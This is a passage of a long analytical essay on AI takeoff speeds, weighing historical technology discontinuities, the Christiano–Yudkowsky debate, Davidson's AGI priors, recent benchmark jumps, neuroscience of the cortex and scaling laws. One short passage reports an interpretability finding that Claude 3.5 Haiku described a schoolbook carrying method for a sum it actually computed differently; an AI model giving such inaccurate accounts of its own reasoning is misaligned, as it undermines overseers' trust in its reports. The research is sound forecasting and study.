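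The main weakness is that AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The researcher Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by surveying 50 technologies, and judged that 12, or 24 percent, had seen a big discontinuity. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the rate would be 8 percent.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The Great Eastern, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years. On a linear or exponential trend, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve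 the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Takeoff models produce this kind of hyperbolic growth when the feedback exponent p is above 1.

### Several base rates from the same data

AI Impacts' data support several estimates of the chance of a large, robust discontinuity in some measure of AI over the next ten years.

- Trends had about 0.001 such discontinuities a year on average, which makes 1 percent over ten years.
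- About 1.4 percent of new data points were such discontinuities. If AI sets twenty new records in ten years, the chance is 25 percent.
- About 14 percent of all progress came from them, so a given level of ability has a 14 percent chance of falling inside one.
- About 32 percent of trends had one at some point, though some of those trends run for thousands of years.

The first answer is probably too low for AI, because a field that makes a century's ordinary progress in a decade has more opportunities for sudden jumps. The third seems most relevant to takeoff, because it concerns a particular stretch of progress and doesn't depend on how quickly AI gets there.

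A discontinuity of less than a hundred years could also produce a fast takeoff. If ten years of progress at the old pace separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it, a ten-year discontinuity would be enough, and 16 of the 38 trends had a robust one of at least that size. A lasting increase in the rate of progress would also be enough. Grace counted relatively sharp changes of rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace warned that the link between rate changes and discontinuities was a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should also expect faster progress afterwards.

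AI Impacts concluded that no argument it had seen justified expecting a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It also called this an open question, since many people who had thought about it disagreed. It had then verified only about five discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. After finding many more, Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. "Extremely low" may therefore understate the base rate.

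One argument for fast takeoff is that a company with one human-level AI could quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts rejected this argument because the same is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying can therefore magnify a jump in capability that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

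Its reply about self-improvement was weaker. It noted that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate the world, but added that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change that assessment. Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion partly meets that condition, although its results depend heavily on the priors for its inputs.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

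Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives a reason to expect AI to follow the smoother trends. It is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. So before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build merely very powerful AI, which will already transform the world. Christiano expected the gap between the two to last years, rather than months or decades. He made the same argument about money. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum six months earlier to train one that could radically transform the world.

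The argument holds only if people are trying hard to build the slightly worse version, and this condition seems to matter in AI Impacts' data. Sixteen of the trends measured features of products that are good to have but not the main point, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. But its shells were small and its aim was poor, and Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. AI companies, by contrast, are trying very hard to make their systems useful.

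In the 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that breakthroughs always have precursors but denied that the precursors have comparable effects. An hour before Fermi's uranium pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower than the one that worked. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought nuclear weapons and human evolution were better guides to AI than industries in which many competitors make small improvements.

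Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that there is a huge gap between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. At 0.999, a single neutron starts a chain of about 1,000 neutrons on average before the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 the reaction can keep growing until something stops it.

Yudkowsky made the same charge against the gradualists, writing of Christiano's reasoning that "there's an argument from ignorance at the core of all this." Christiano had set human evolution aside because evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that make humans so powerful, whereas AI developers will be. Yudkowsky objected that this only shows AI might develop differently, and that Christiano then assumed smooth progress by default.

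That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks smoothness needs no evidence. But the count of past jumps is some evidence for it, and Yudkowsky's examples don't show how often precursors have little effect. He described one of his own scenarios as a model that nothing had ruled out. Such a model can refute the claim that a nearly finished technology must have nearly the impact of the finished one, but it doesn't make a jump probable.

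His examples are also more mixed than they look. Nuclear weapons brought a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The Wright Flyer was the first powered plane to fly, but it could reach only about 30 miles an hour. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain just one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump in 1956.

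The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, fits both men's views. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one had the range to do it. The first plane to cross was about four times as fast as the best liners, and AI Impacts counts the flight as a 351-year discontinuity in delivering a military payload. Grace estimates that if the Wright Flyer had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Similarly, an AI could get better at research tasks for years, then abruptly speed up research once it could do a whole project alone. Someone who followed its individual skills might see the speedup coming.

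### Which past cases count?

Robin Hanson wanted forecasters to test their concepts on familiar cases before applying them to AI. In his December 2008 post *Test Near, Apply Far*, he advised against inventing abstractions that deal only with distant things, according to a summary by MinibearRex (2012). By this standard, someone who expects a jump from self-improvement should first show that the concept explains something people have already observed.

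Yudkowsky responded by asking whether chips would have improved at the same pace if, in 1970, it had become possible to run the equivalent of a human researcher on a computer in real time. He also asked which abstractions Hanson would use to answer, and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted them. I think this is a good reply to the demand for vetted theories, because it's reasonable to expect some effect on chip progress without one. But a takeoff forecast depends on how large the effect would be, and the thought experiment doesn't settle that.

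Hanson's view has changed little. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader replied that the first two seem to go together, since an ability to self-improve would cause fast progress. If each has a 10 percent chance and all three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 percent. If the first two always occur together and the third is independent of them, the chance is 1 percent.

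Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He complained that the possible analogies are unlimited and that everyone has a different one, in a passage Hanson quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*. Scott Alexander parodied such exchanges in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, with one argument that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle and another that it will be fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

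The partition problem arises here too, because AI's chance of jumping depends on which technologies one groups it with, just as the chance that Keynes's traveller was French depended on how one grouped the countries. Unlike his groupings, a reference class comes with data. The table below shows some of the classes one could draw from AI Impacts' trends, counting every discontinuity of at least 100 years, robust or not. The last column uses Walley's model with s = 2.

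| Reference class | Trends with a large discontinuity | Share | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All trends | 15 of 38 | 39% | 38 to 43% |
| Features of products | 11 of 16 | 69% | 61 to 72% |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 3 of 8 | 38% | 30 to 50% |
| Overall performance of products | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0 to 25% |
| Chess and image recognition | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0 to 50% |

The full set of trends gives a narrow interval, but it includes technologies very different from AI, such as pyramids. The two AI trends are the most relevant, but their interval is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. To choose between these classes, a forecaster needs some theory of how technologies improve, so that she can judge which similarities affect the chance of a jump. She can partly test such a theory on the other trends. Christiano's idea that people's efforts smooth out progress does fairly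 well on this test, because the measures closest to a product's purpose had no large jumps.

In *New report*, his announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky suggested another way to end this back-and-forth. Each side would write down a curve for the returns on investing in intelligence, and others could then check which curves past observations rule out.

### Laplace's rule and its replacement

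In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used reference classes to estimate when AGI would arrive. Karnofsky's figure of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 comes from this work. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He gave no probability for how long a takeoff would last.

He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they haven't built AGI. He asked what this person should believe about AGI in 2021.

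With its chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a poor answer. If each year counts as an attempt, the first year of AI research had a 50 percent chance of producing AGI. The chance of ten failures in a row was

1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11,

so the rule implies a 91 percent chance of success within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have rejected that in 1956. The figure also depends on what counts as an attempt. It is 83 percent if an attempt takes two years and 99 percent if it takes a month.

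The rule would do no better on takeoff. If each year after the arrival of human-level AI counts as one attempt to get far beyond it, the rule gives a 50 percent chance that takeoff lasts a year or less. If each month is an attempt, the chance is 92 percent, and if each day is, it is 99.7 percent.

Davidson replaced the rule with a more general one that takes four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success on the first attempt.
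- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start date determines how many failures have happened so far. Davidson mainly used 1956, with 2000 as an alternative.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or a given percentage increase in total research or computing power.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v), where 1/N is the chance on the first trial and a larger v means each failure lowers the chance less. Davidson's central choice for yearly trials was N = 300 and v = 1. The 64 failures up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so decades without AGI were weak evidence that it was still far away. The chance of AGI in the following 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or about 4 percent.

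Davidson used reference classes to estimate N, the most important input. One class was technologies that a serious scientific field considers feasible and is trying to build. His 11 examples of these took a median of 75 years. Another was the much rarer technologies that transform work and society. He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N, but thought all these arguments fairly weak and said that someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

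Counting trials by research effort raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15 percent, because both were growing quickly. Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30 percent and assigned the remaining 10 percent to AGI being impossible. This produced the 8 percent that Karnofsky used, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

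Those numbers now look very low. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The calendar-year version of Davidson's rule gives about a 0.3 percent chance of AGI in 2027. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI was to AGI and offered the result as a prior for others to update, so the gap doesn't refute his method. But anyone who still used 8 percent would be ignoring most of what researchers have learned since 2021.

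### Do recent benchmark scores count as jumps?

AI Impacts said it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial one on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Progress on two tests may qualify.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026. Humans could solve all of its environments, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

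ARC-AGI-3 can't show a discontinuity yet under AI Impacts' method, which needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. We also can't infer much from a low starting score. If a test consists of puzzles that people can solve and current models can't, models will start near zero however good they are at other things.

The Remote Labor Index has a longer history, but its trend is so steep that even a big gain equals only a short period of earlier progress. Anthropic's comparison gave two other leading models about 21 percent. Suppose 21 percent had been the highest score in September 2026. The score would have risen by 18.5 points in 11 months, and the 20 points gained by November would equal about a year of progress at that rate. Subtracting the two months between September and November leaves a discontinuity of ten months. If the earlier trend was exponential, the discontinuity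 would be about six weeks.

At that linear rate, the whole scale from 0 to 100 percent covers only five years of progress, so no advance could register as a ten-year discontinuity. The absence of one is therefore not evidence that AI progress is smooth.

A bounded score can also jump when capability doesn't. Treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as the chance that a model solves a task, and suppose its odds of doing so multiply by 234 every eight months. If the score was exactly 1 percent in March 2026, it would have moved like this:

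| Date | Score | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 0.004% | |
| March 2026 | 1% | 1 |
| November 2026 | 70% | 69 |
| July 2027 | 99.8% | 30 |

In this example the odds improve at the same rate throughout, but most of the gain in score comes in one eight-month period. I chose the multiplier to fit the actual scores, so this isn't evidence that capability grew steadily. A sudden improvement in the summer of 2026 would fit them equally well. The step from 70.3 to 100 percent doesn't measure progress either, since the same model got both scores and only the setup changed.

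The jump in the Remote Labor Index could occur because an agent has to get a whole project right. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 83.2 percent of the time finishes 2.5 percent of projects. If its reliability rises to 95.7 percent, it finishes about 41 percent. Cutting errors per step to about a quarter therefore increases the number of finished projects sixteenfold.

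That jump is real for a client who pays only for finished work, just as the first transatlantic flight was for anyone in a hurry to cross the ocean. A forecast of takeoff would benefit from a measure without an upper limit, such as METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Growth on that measure has roughly doubled in pace, well short of the tenfold speed-up that would fit ten years of progress into one.

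## What has neuroscience settled, and what has it not?

Forecasters who can't agree on which past technologies resemble AI can also look at brains, the only systems known to have invented science and industry. Findings about brains could change how much credence to give three mechanism hypotheses:

- Intelligence rests on one fairly simple learning method. If nobody has found that method yet, finding it could cause a sudden jump.
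- Intelligence rests on many separate parts. Researchers would probably add these one by one, so a jump is likely only if the others don't work until the last few are in place.
- Individual brains matter less than accumulated culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on. A better brain design would then make less difference.

These hypotheses can overlap, since a simple learning method might need culture to achieve much.

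AI Impacts mentions that deep learning may already be the simple method and just need adjustment and more hardware. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a simple method exists, and a 70 percent chance that AI companies already use it if it does. That leaves only an 18 percent chance that a simple method exists and could still surprise everyone.

Something similar may have happened in evolution. Mice and people both have a layered cortex, and their last common ancestor lived more than 80 million years ago. If the cortex runs a simple and powerful method, mammals had it for tens of millions of years before humans built rockets.

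### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument from biology for a sudden jump goes like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives. Their lineages separated six or seven million years ago, and where their DNA lines up, only about 1.2 percent of the letters differ.
2. Their achievements are vastly different. Humans have built nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones.
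3. So a small change to a brain can cross a threshold beyond which it achieves vastly more, and AI may cross a similar threshold.

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky stressed how many abilities humans gained together. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people. Those brains could also learn nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He concluded that a small change in design can make many subjects learnable at once.

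We can't infer much from the 1.2 percent difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, because it amounts to about 35 million letters and nobody knows how many of those differences affect the brain. The short time since the two lineages split is better evidence, because natural selection can make only a limited number of useful changes in six or seven million years.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at both, even though natural selection didn't favor them. Passing on knowledge helps a group enormously but barely helps the individual who does it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should pick up such gains along the way. Christiano adds that if this explanation was plausible to begin with, the human case is only limited evidence for a threshold. If the explanation had a 50 percent chance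 of being true, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is at most twice as probable with a threshold as without one.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* answers that evolution takes small steps and can't see ahead, so if ability rose quickly anyway, there must be "cliffs" where a small change in design makes a big difference. AI researchers could come across these too. The essay also argues that researchers probably don't select for intelligence directly, since they mostly use narrow measures instead. It presents all this as only weak evidence for a jump. A commenter thought even that claim was too strong, because if evolution began selecting for intelligence late, progress since then may have been fast but continuous.

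In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers three possible main reasons why other animals never developed advanced culture. He gives 40 percent credence to cultural skills not being very useful to animals whose other abilities fall well short of ours, 45 percent to evolution not selecting for those skills directly, and 15 percent to the skills being too complex. Only the second explanation fits Christiano's reply well.

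Ngo cites research on copying to argue that a small improvement in learning could make culture much more valuable. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill survives about 10 rounds of copying on average. At 95 percent it survives about 20, and at 99 percent about 100. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still rise smoothly as learning improves.

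Ngo also thinks AI researchers can overlook simple ideas for a long time, as when the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that evolution wasn't overlooking anything. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the student had been working on something else.

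Shah and Ngo also disagreed about a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Ngo came to think a very fast takeoff only slightly more likely, which seems about right given how little anyone can test.

### Brains or culture?

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. People with brains much like ours therefore spent 96 percent of that time without farms, cities or writing. Most of the gap in achievement arose without any large change in the brain.

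In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. On tasks about space, quantities and cause and effect, both groups got about 68 percent right. On social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration, the children got about 74 percent right and the chimpanzees 36 percent. These results fit the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people owe most of their success to what they learn from each other. But the children were only two, so the tests don't show that chimpanzees reason as well as adult humans.

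Chimpanzees raised in human homes were exposed to human culture but did not learn engineering. The ability to absorb culture is a feature of individual brains, and a small change in the brain might have produced it.

If culture explains the rapid growth in human abilities, the human case is a weaker guide to AI. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities took off when people began to keep what earlier generations had learned, and that AI training has no comparable loss of knowledge to overcome. Language models already learn from much of what humanity has written down, so they can't get that gain a second time.

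### Counting neurons

In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues published a new count of the cells in the human brain. They turned the brains of four men into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples of it. The brains averaged 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion, with six or seven billion in the cortex.

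Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. A rodent species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as heavy, but among primates the brain is only about 11 times as heavy. Humans fit the primate pattern. A rodent with as many neurons as a human, about 86 billion, would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

If scale alone explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, AI could cross a similar gap quickly without any discontinuity. Suppose a network three times as large also needs three times as much data, and so nine times as much computation. If effective computing power for training keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, developers would reach that ninefold increase in about 11 months.

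Yudkowsky doubts that brain size alone explains human intelligence. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an early hominid's brain had only needed to be four times as large, he would have expected humans to appear much sooner. He thinks better algorithms made most of the difference. He adds that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. More efficient algorithms would have let it shrink and do the same work, but it grew, which suggests that extra thinking still brought large benefits. This is a reasonable inference about our ancestors, though larger social groups might also have made thinking more valuable.

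Counting neurons can't settle the matter, because two brains with the same number of neurons may run different algorithms. Elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people, but 98 percent of these are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex.

Dolphins are harder to explain. In 2014 a team in Denmark estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, nearly twice the human figure from similar methods. Herculano-Houzel doubts that whales and dolphins have so many. If the estimate is right, a large number of cortical neurons isn't enough to produce technology, but we still wouldn't know whether dolphins lack the right algorithm, the right culture or only hands.

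### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs basically the same operation on different inputs. The cortex has roughly the same six layers almost everywhere. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The animals learned to see with it. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille.

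But the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones. Areas of the cortex also differ more than their shared six layers suggest. The motor cortex has very little of layer 4, and a 2018 study of mice found that most types of excitatory neuron in the visual cortex didn't appear in a frontal area that helps to plan movement. In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued that the cortex may combine many kinds of basic computation. Crows and parrots have no six-layered cortex but solve problems about as well as some primates, so the six-layered design isn't the only one that works.

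Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks by contrast that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that learn from scratch. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* calls this view "somewhat iconoclastic".

The size of the genome supports part of this view. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or 775 megabytes. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would fill about 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Genes therefore have to specify general rules for growth and learning instead of individual connections.

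The rules could still be complex, because the genome has plenty of room for dozens of separate learning methods and built-in drives. One percent of it could hold 150,000 lines of computer code, and a programmer using standard libraries can define and train a small language model in a few hundred lines.

### How much computing does a brain do?

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, and that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. One high-end AI chip can do about 10¹⁵. If 10¹⁵ is enough, a data centre with 100,000 such chips could in principle perform 30 years' worth of a brain's computation in less than three hours. Across Carlsmith's full range, it would take from about a minute and a half to 11 days.

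If someone discovered a method as efficient as the brain's, a shortage of hardware probably wouldn't slow them down for long. This would make any resulting jump in AI capabilities larger, but it doesn't make the discovery more likely.

### Maps of the wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons, 50 million synapses and more than 8,000 cell types. In 2025 researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and their partners released one of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

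In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together they were. Inhibitory neurons tended to connect to particular types of cell. The wiring is far from random, but an innate plan, learning or both could have produced these patterns.

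A connectome maps the connections between one animal's neurons at a single moment. It doesn't show how those connections changed as the animal learned, or what rule governed the changes. In 2024, researchers built a model of the fly's motion-detecting system using the wiring from a connectome, then trained it on a visual task to find the settings the connectome lacked. The model predicted the activity of many real neurons well, but its learning method came from AI rather than from the connectome.

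The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but they still can't predict everything it does. Better maps of other brains may therefore explain less than we expect. The fly brain has thousands of cell types, which is some evidence that brains are made of many separate parts. But it is weak evidence about human intelligence, since many of those cell types belong to circuits for tasks such as detecting motion.

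### Byrnes's case for a sharp takeoff

Byrnes has made the strongest current case from neuroscience for a sharp takeoff, in two 2025 essays on "foom" and "doom". He expects that language models will never become superintelligent and that AI that learns as the brain does will replace them in perhaps 5 to 25 years. His evidence is that the cortex exists, that a fairly small genome can describe the brain, and that humans separated from chimpanzees recently. There are dozens of conflicting theories about the layers of the cortex. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that no one has discovered yet.

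He then explains why the takeoff would be sharp. Language models quickly reach human level in many subjects by imitating what people write. A brain-like AI would have to work out language and everything else for itself, so almost any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from being useful. He guesses that once such an AI can do impressive things that language models can't, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario puts that gap at millions of person-years. He expects the whole change to take 0 to 2 years, even without AI speeding up the research, though part of that range is longer than a fast takeoff.

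Byrnes also guesses that training such an AI would take a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Spread over 30 years of human learning, that would be 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Developers could run them in huge data centres and combine them with language models, so he expects AI to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He also pointed out that a simple idea can take years to work out. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years of research.

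Greenblatt used the game of Go to estimate how long AI might take to pass through the human range. AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch, as Byrnes's AI would, and Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human player to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. At the recent growth rate of 10.7 times a year, that would take 1.4 to 2.4 years. He expects AI in general to gain less from each increase in computation, and his estimate of that gain implies a factor of nearly 40,000, or about four and a half years. If the data centres already existed, developers could make part of that increase at once.

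Another commenter argued that evolution must have found the brain's methods one at a time, with each useful on its own. The commenter suggested that there might be 20 of them, each hard to discover, and that an AI with half of them could be useful but expensive to run. Someone else answered that engineers developed the steam engine in small steps too, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece might find that it doesn't run until the last piece is added. Byrnes answers that a half-finished brain-like AI wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do.

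Neuroscience hasn't established whether the cortex uses one important idea or twenty, and this exchange depends on the answer. Byrnes is right that the brain proves some very efficient learning method is possible, but the fact that nobody understands the method isn't evidence that its last missing piece will be small. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is therefore the weakest part of his case for a sharp takeoff, which depends on it.

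Byrnes's case also requires language models to fall short. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he said he would have been surprised by how capable they had become, and that he no longer predicted a "plateau". He still thought they would struggle in areas no human had explored. In his 2025 essay he had used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant solution. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is good evidence that language models can help people go beyond existing human knowledge when a computer can check the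 answer. It doesn't show what a model can do alone, because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. It is weaker evidence about Byrnes's main test, which is whether a model can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

A reader of the interview in effect raised the cultural explanation, suggesting that a million copies of a future Claude could each gather a week of experience and Anthropic could train the next model on all of it. Byrnes expected models trained this way to lock in their own mistakes and eventually get worse. If he is wrong, AI could build up knowledge much faster than people do, and takeoff could be fast without new insight from the brain.

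### Which hypothesis does each finding favour?

The strengths in this table are rough judgements.

| Finding | What it favours | How strongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans separated from chimpanzees recently | A small change with large effects, in brains or in culture | Weakly |
| Farming came late, and young children match chimpanzees on physical tasks | Culture | Moderately |
| Human neuron counts fit the primate pattern | Scaling up an old method, more than inventing a new one | Moderately |
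| Pilot whales may have more cortical neurons than people | Culture, bodies or better algorithms, more than size alone | Weakly |
| Areas of the cortex look alike and can take on new jobs | One simple method | Moderately |
| Areas of the cortex differ in their layers and cell types | Many parts | Weakly to moderately |
| The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections | Learning over detailed innate wiring | Strongly |
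| The same genome has room for dozens of methods | Neither one method nor many | Not at all |
| A data centre can match a brain's lifetime of computation | A larger jump, if an efficient method is still missing | Moderately |
| Connectomes show many cell types and orderly wiring | Many parts | Very weakly |

A forecaster shouldn't count every row as separate evidence. The cortex's flexibility and the genome's small size, for example, both show that brains rely heavily on learning. Even a strong finding in favour of one simple method would not show whether AI companies are already using it.

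## What has machine learning research settled, and what has it not?

Researchers can read every connection in a language model and retrain it with one thing changed, which they can't do with a brain. This has helped with all three questions that nobody could answer when the takeoff debate began: what kind of algorithm produces intelligence, how capability grows with computing power and research, and how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Researchers have made the most progress on how capability grows with computing power. They also have their first measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, but these are compatible with both an explosion and a fizzle. They still can't explain most of what happens inside the models.

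### What happens inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Engineers understand the training procedure, but they don't choose the numbers, and knowing all of them isn't enough to explain how the model answers a question. Interpretability researchers are trying to find that explanation.

Interpretability research has come close to explaining how tiny networks work. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that it turns each number into a rotation around a circle and then combines the rotations. They checked this by deleting parts of the calculation, and performance changed as they expected.

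Large models are much harder to interpret than small ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. When it added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

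Engineers know a procedure that produces systems able to prove famous theorems, but they can't say in any detail what the procedure has built. The claim that "nobody knows what produces intelligence" is therefore only partly true now. Engineers also can't tell by examining a model's internals whether a far more efficient procedure remains to be found, and the argument for a sudden jump depends on there being one.

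### How capability grows with computing power

In 2008 Yudkowsky could only guess whether 10,000 times the hardware would make an AI ten times as good. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) replaced part of that guess with data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew, roughly in proportion to

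(computing power)^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

The curve relating computing power to performance depends on the training method. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion. Training each took about the same computing power, but the smaller model learned from more than four times as much text.

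Developers can use these curves to forecast a model's loss. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It didn't need to know how GPT-4 would represent grammar or do arithmetic. Forecasts can become much more precise while a model's inner workings stay unexplained, provided people can repeatedly measure what is being forecast.

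We can't predict from a model's loss which tasks it will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed dozens of "emergent" abilities, tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. This looked like evidence that AI in general would advance in sudden jumps.

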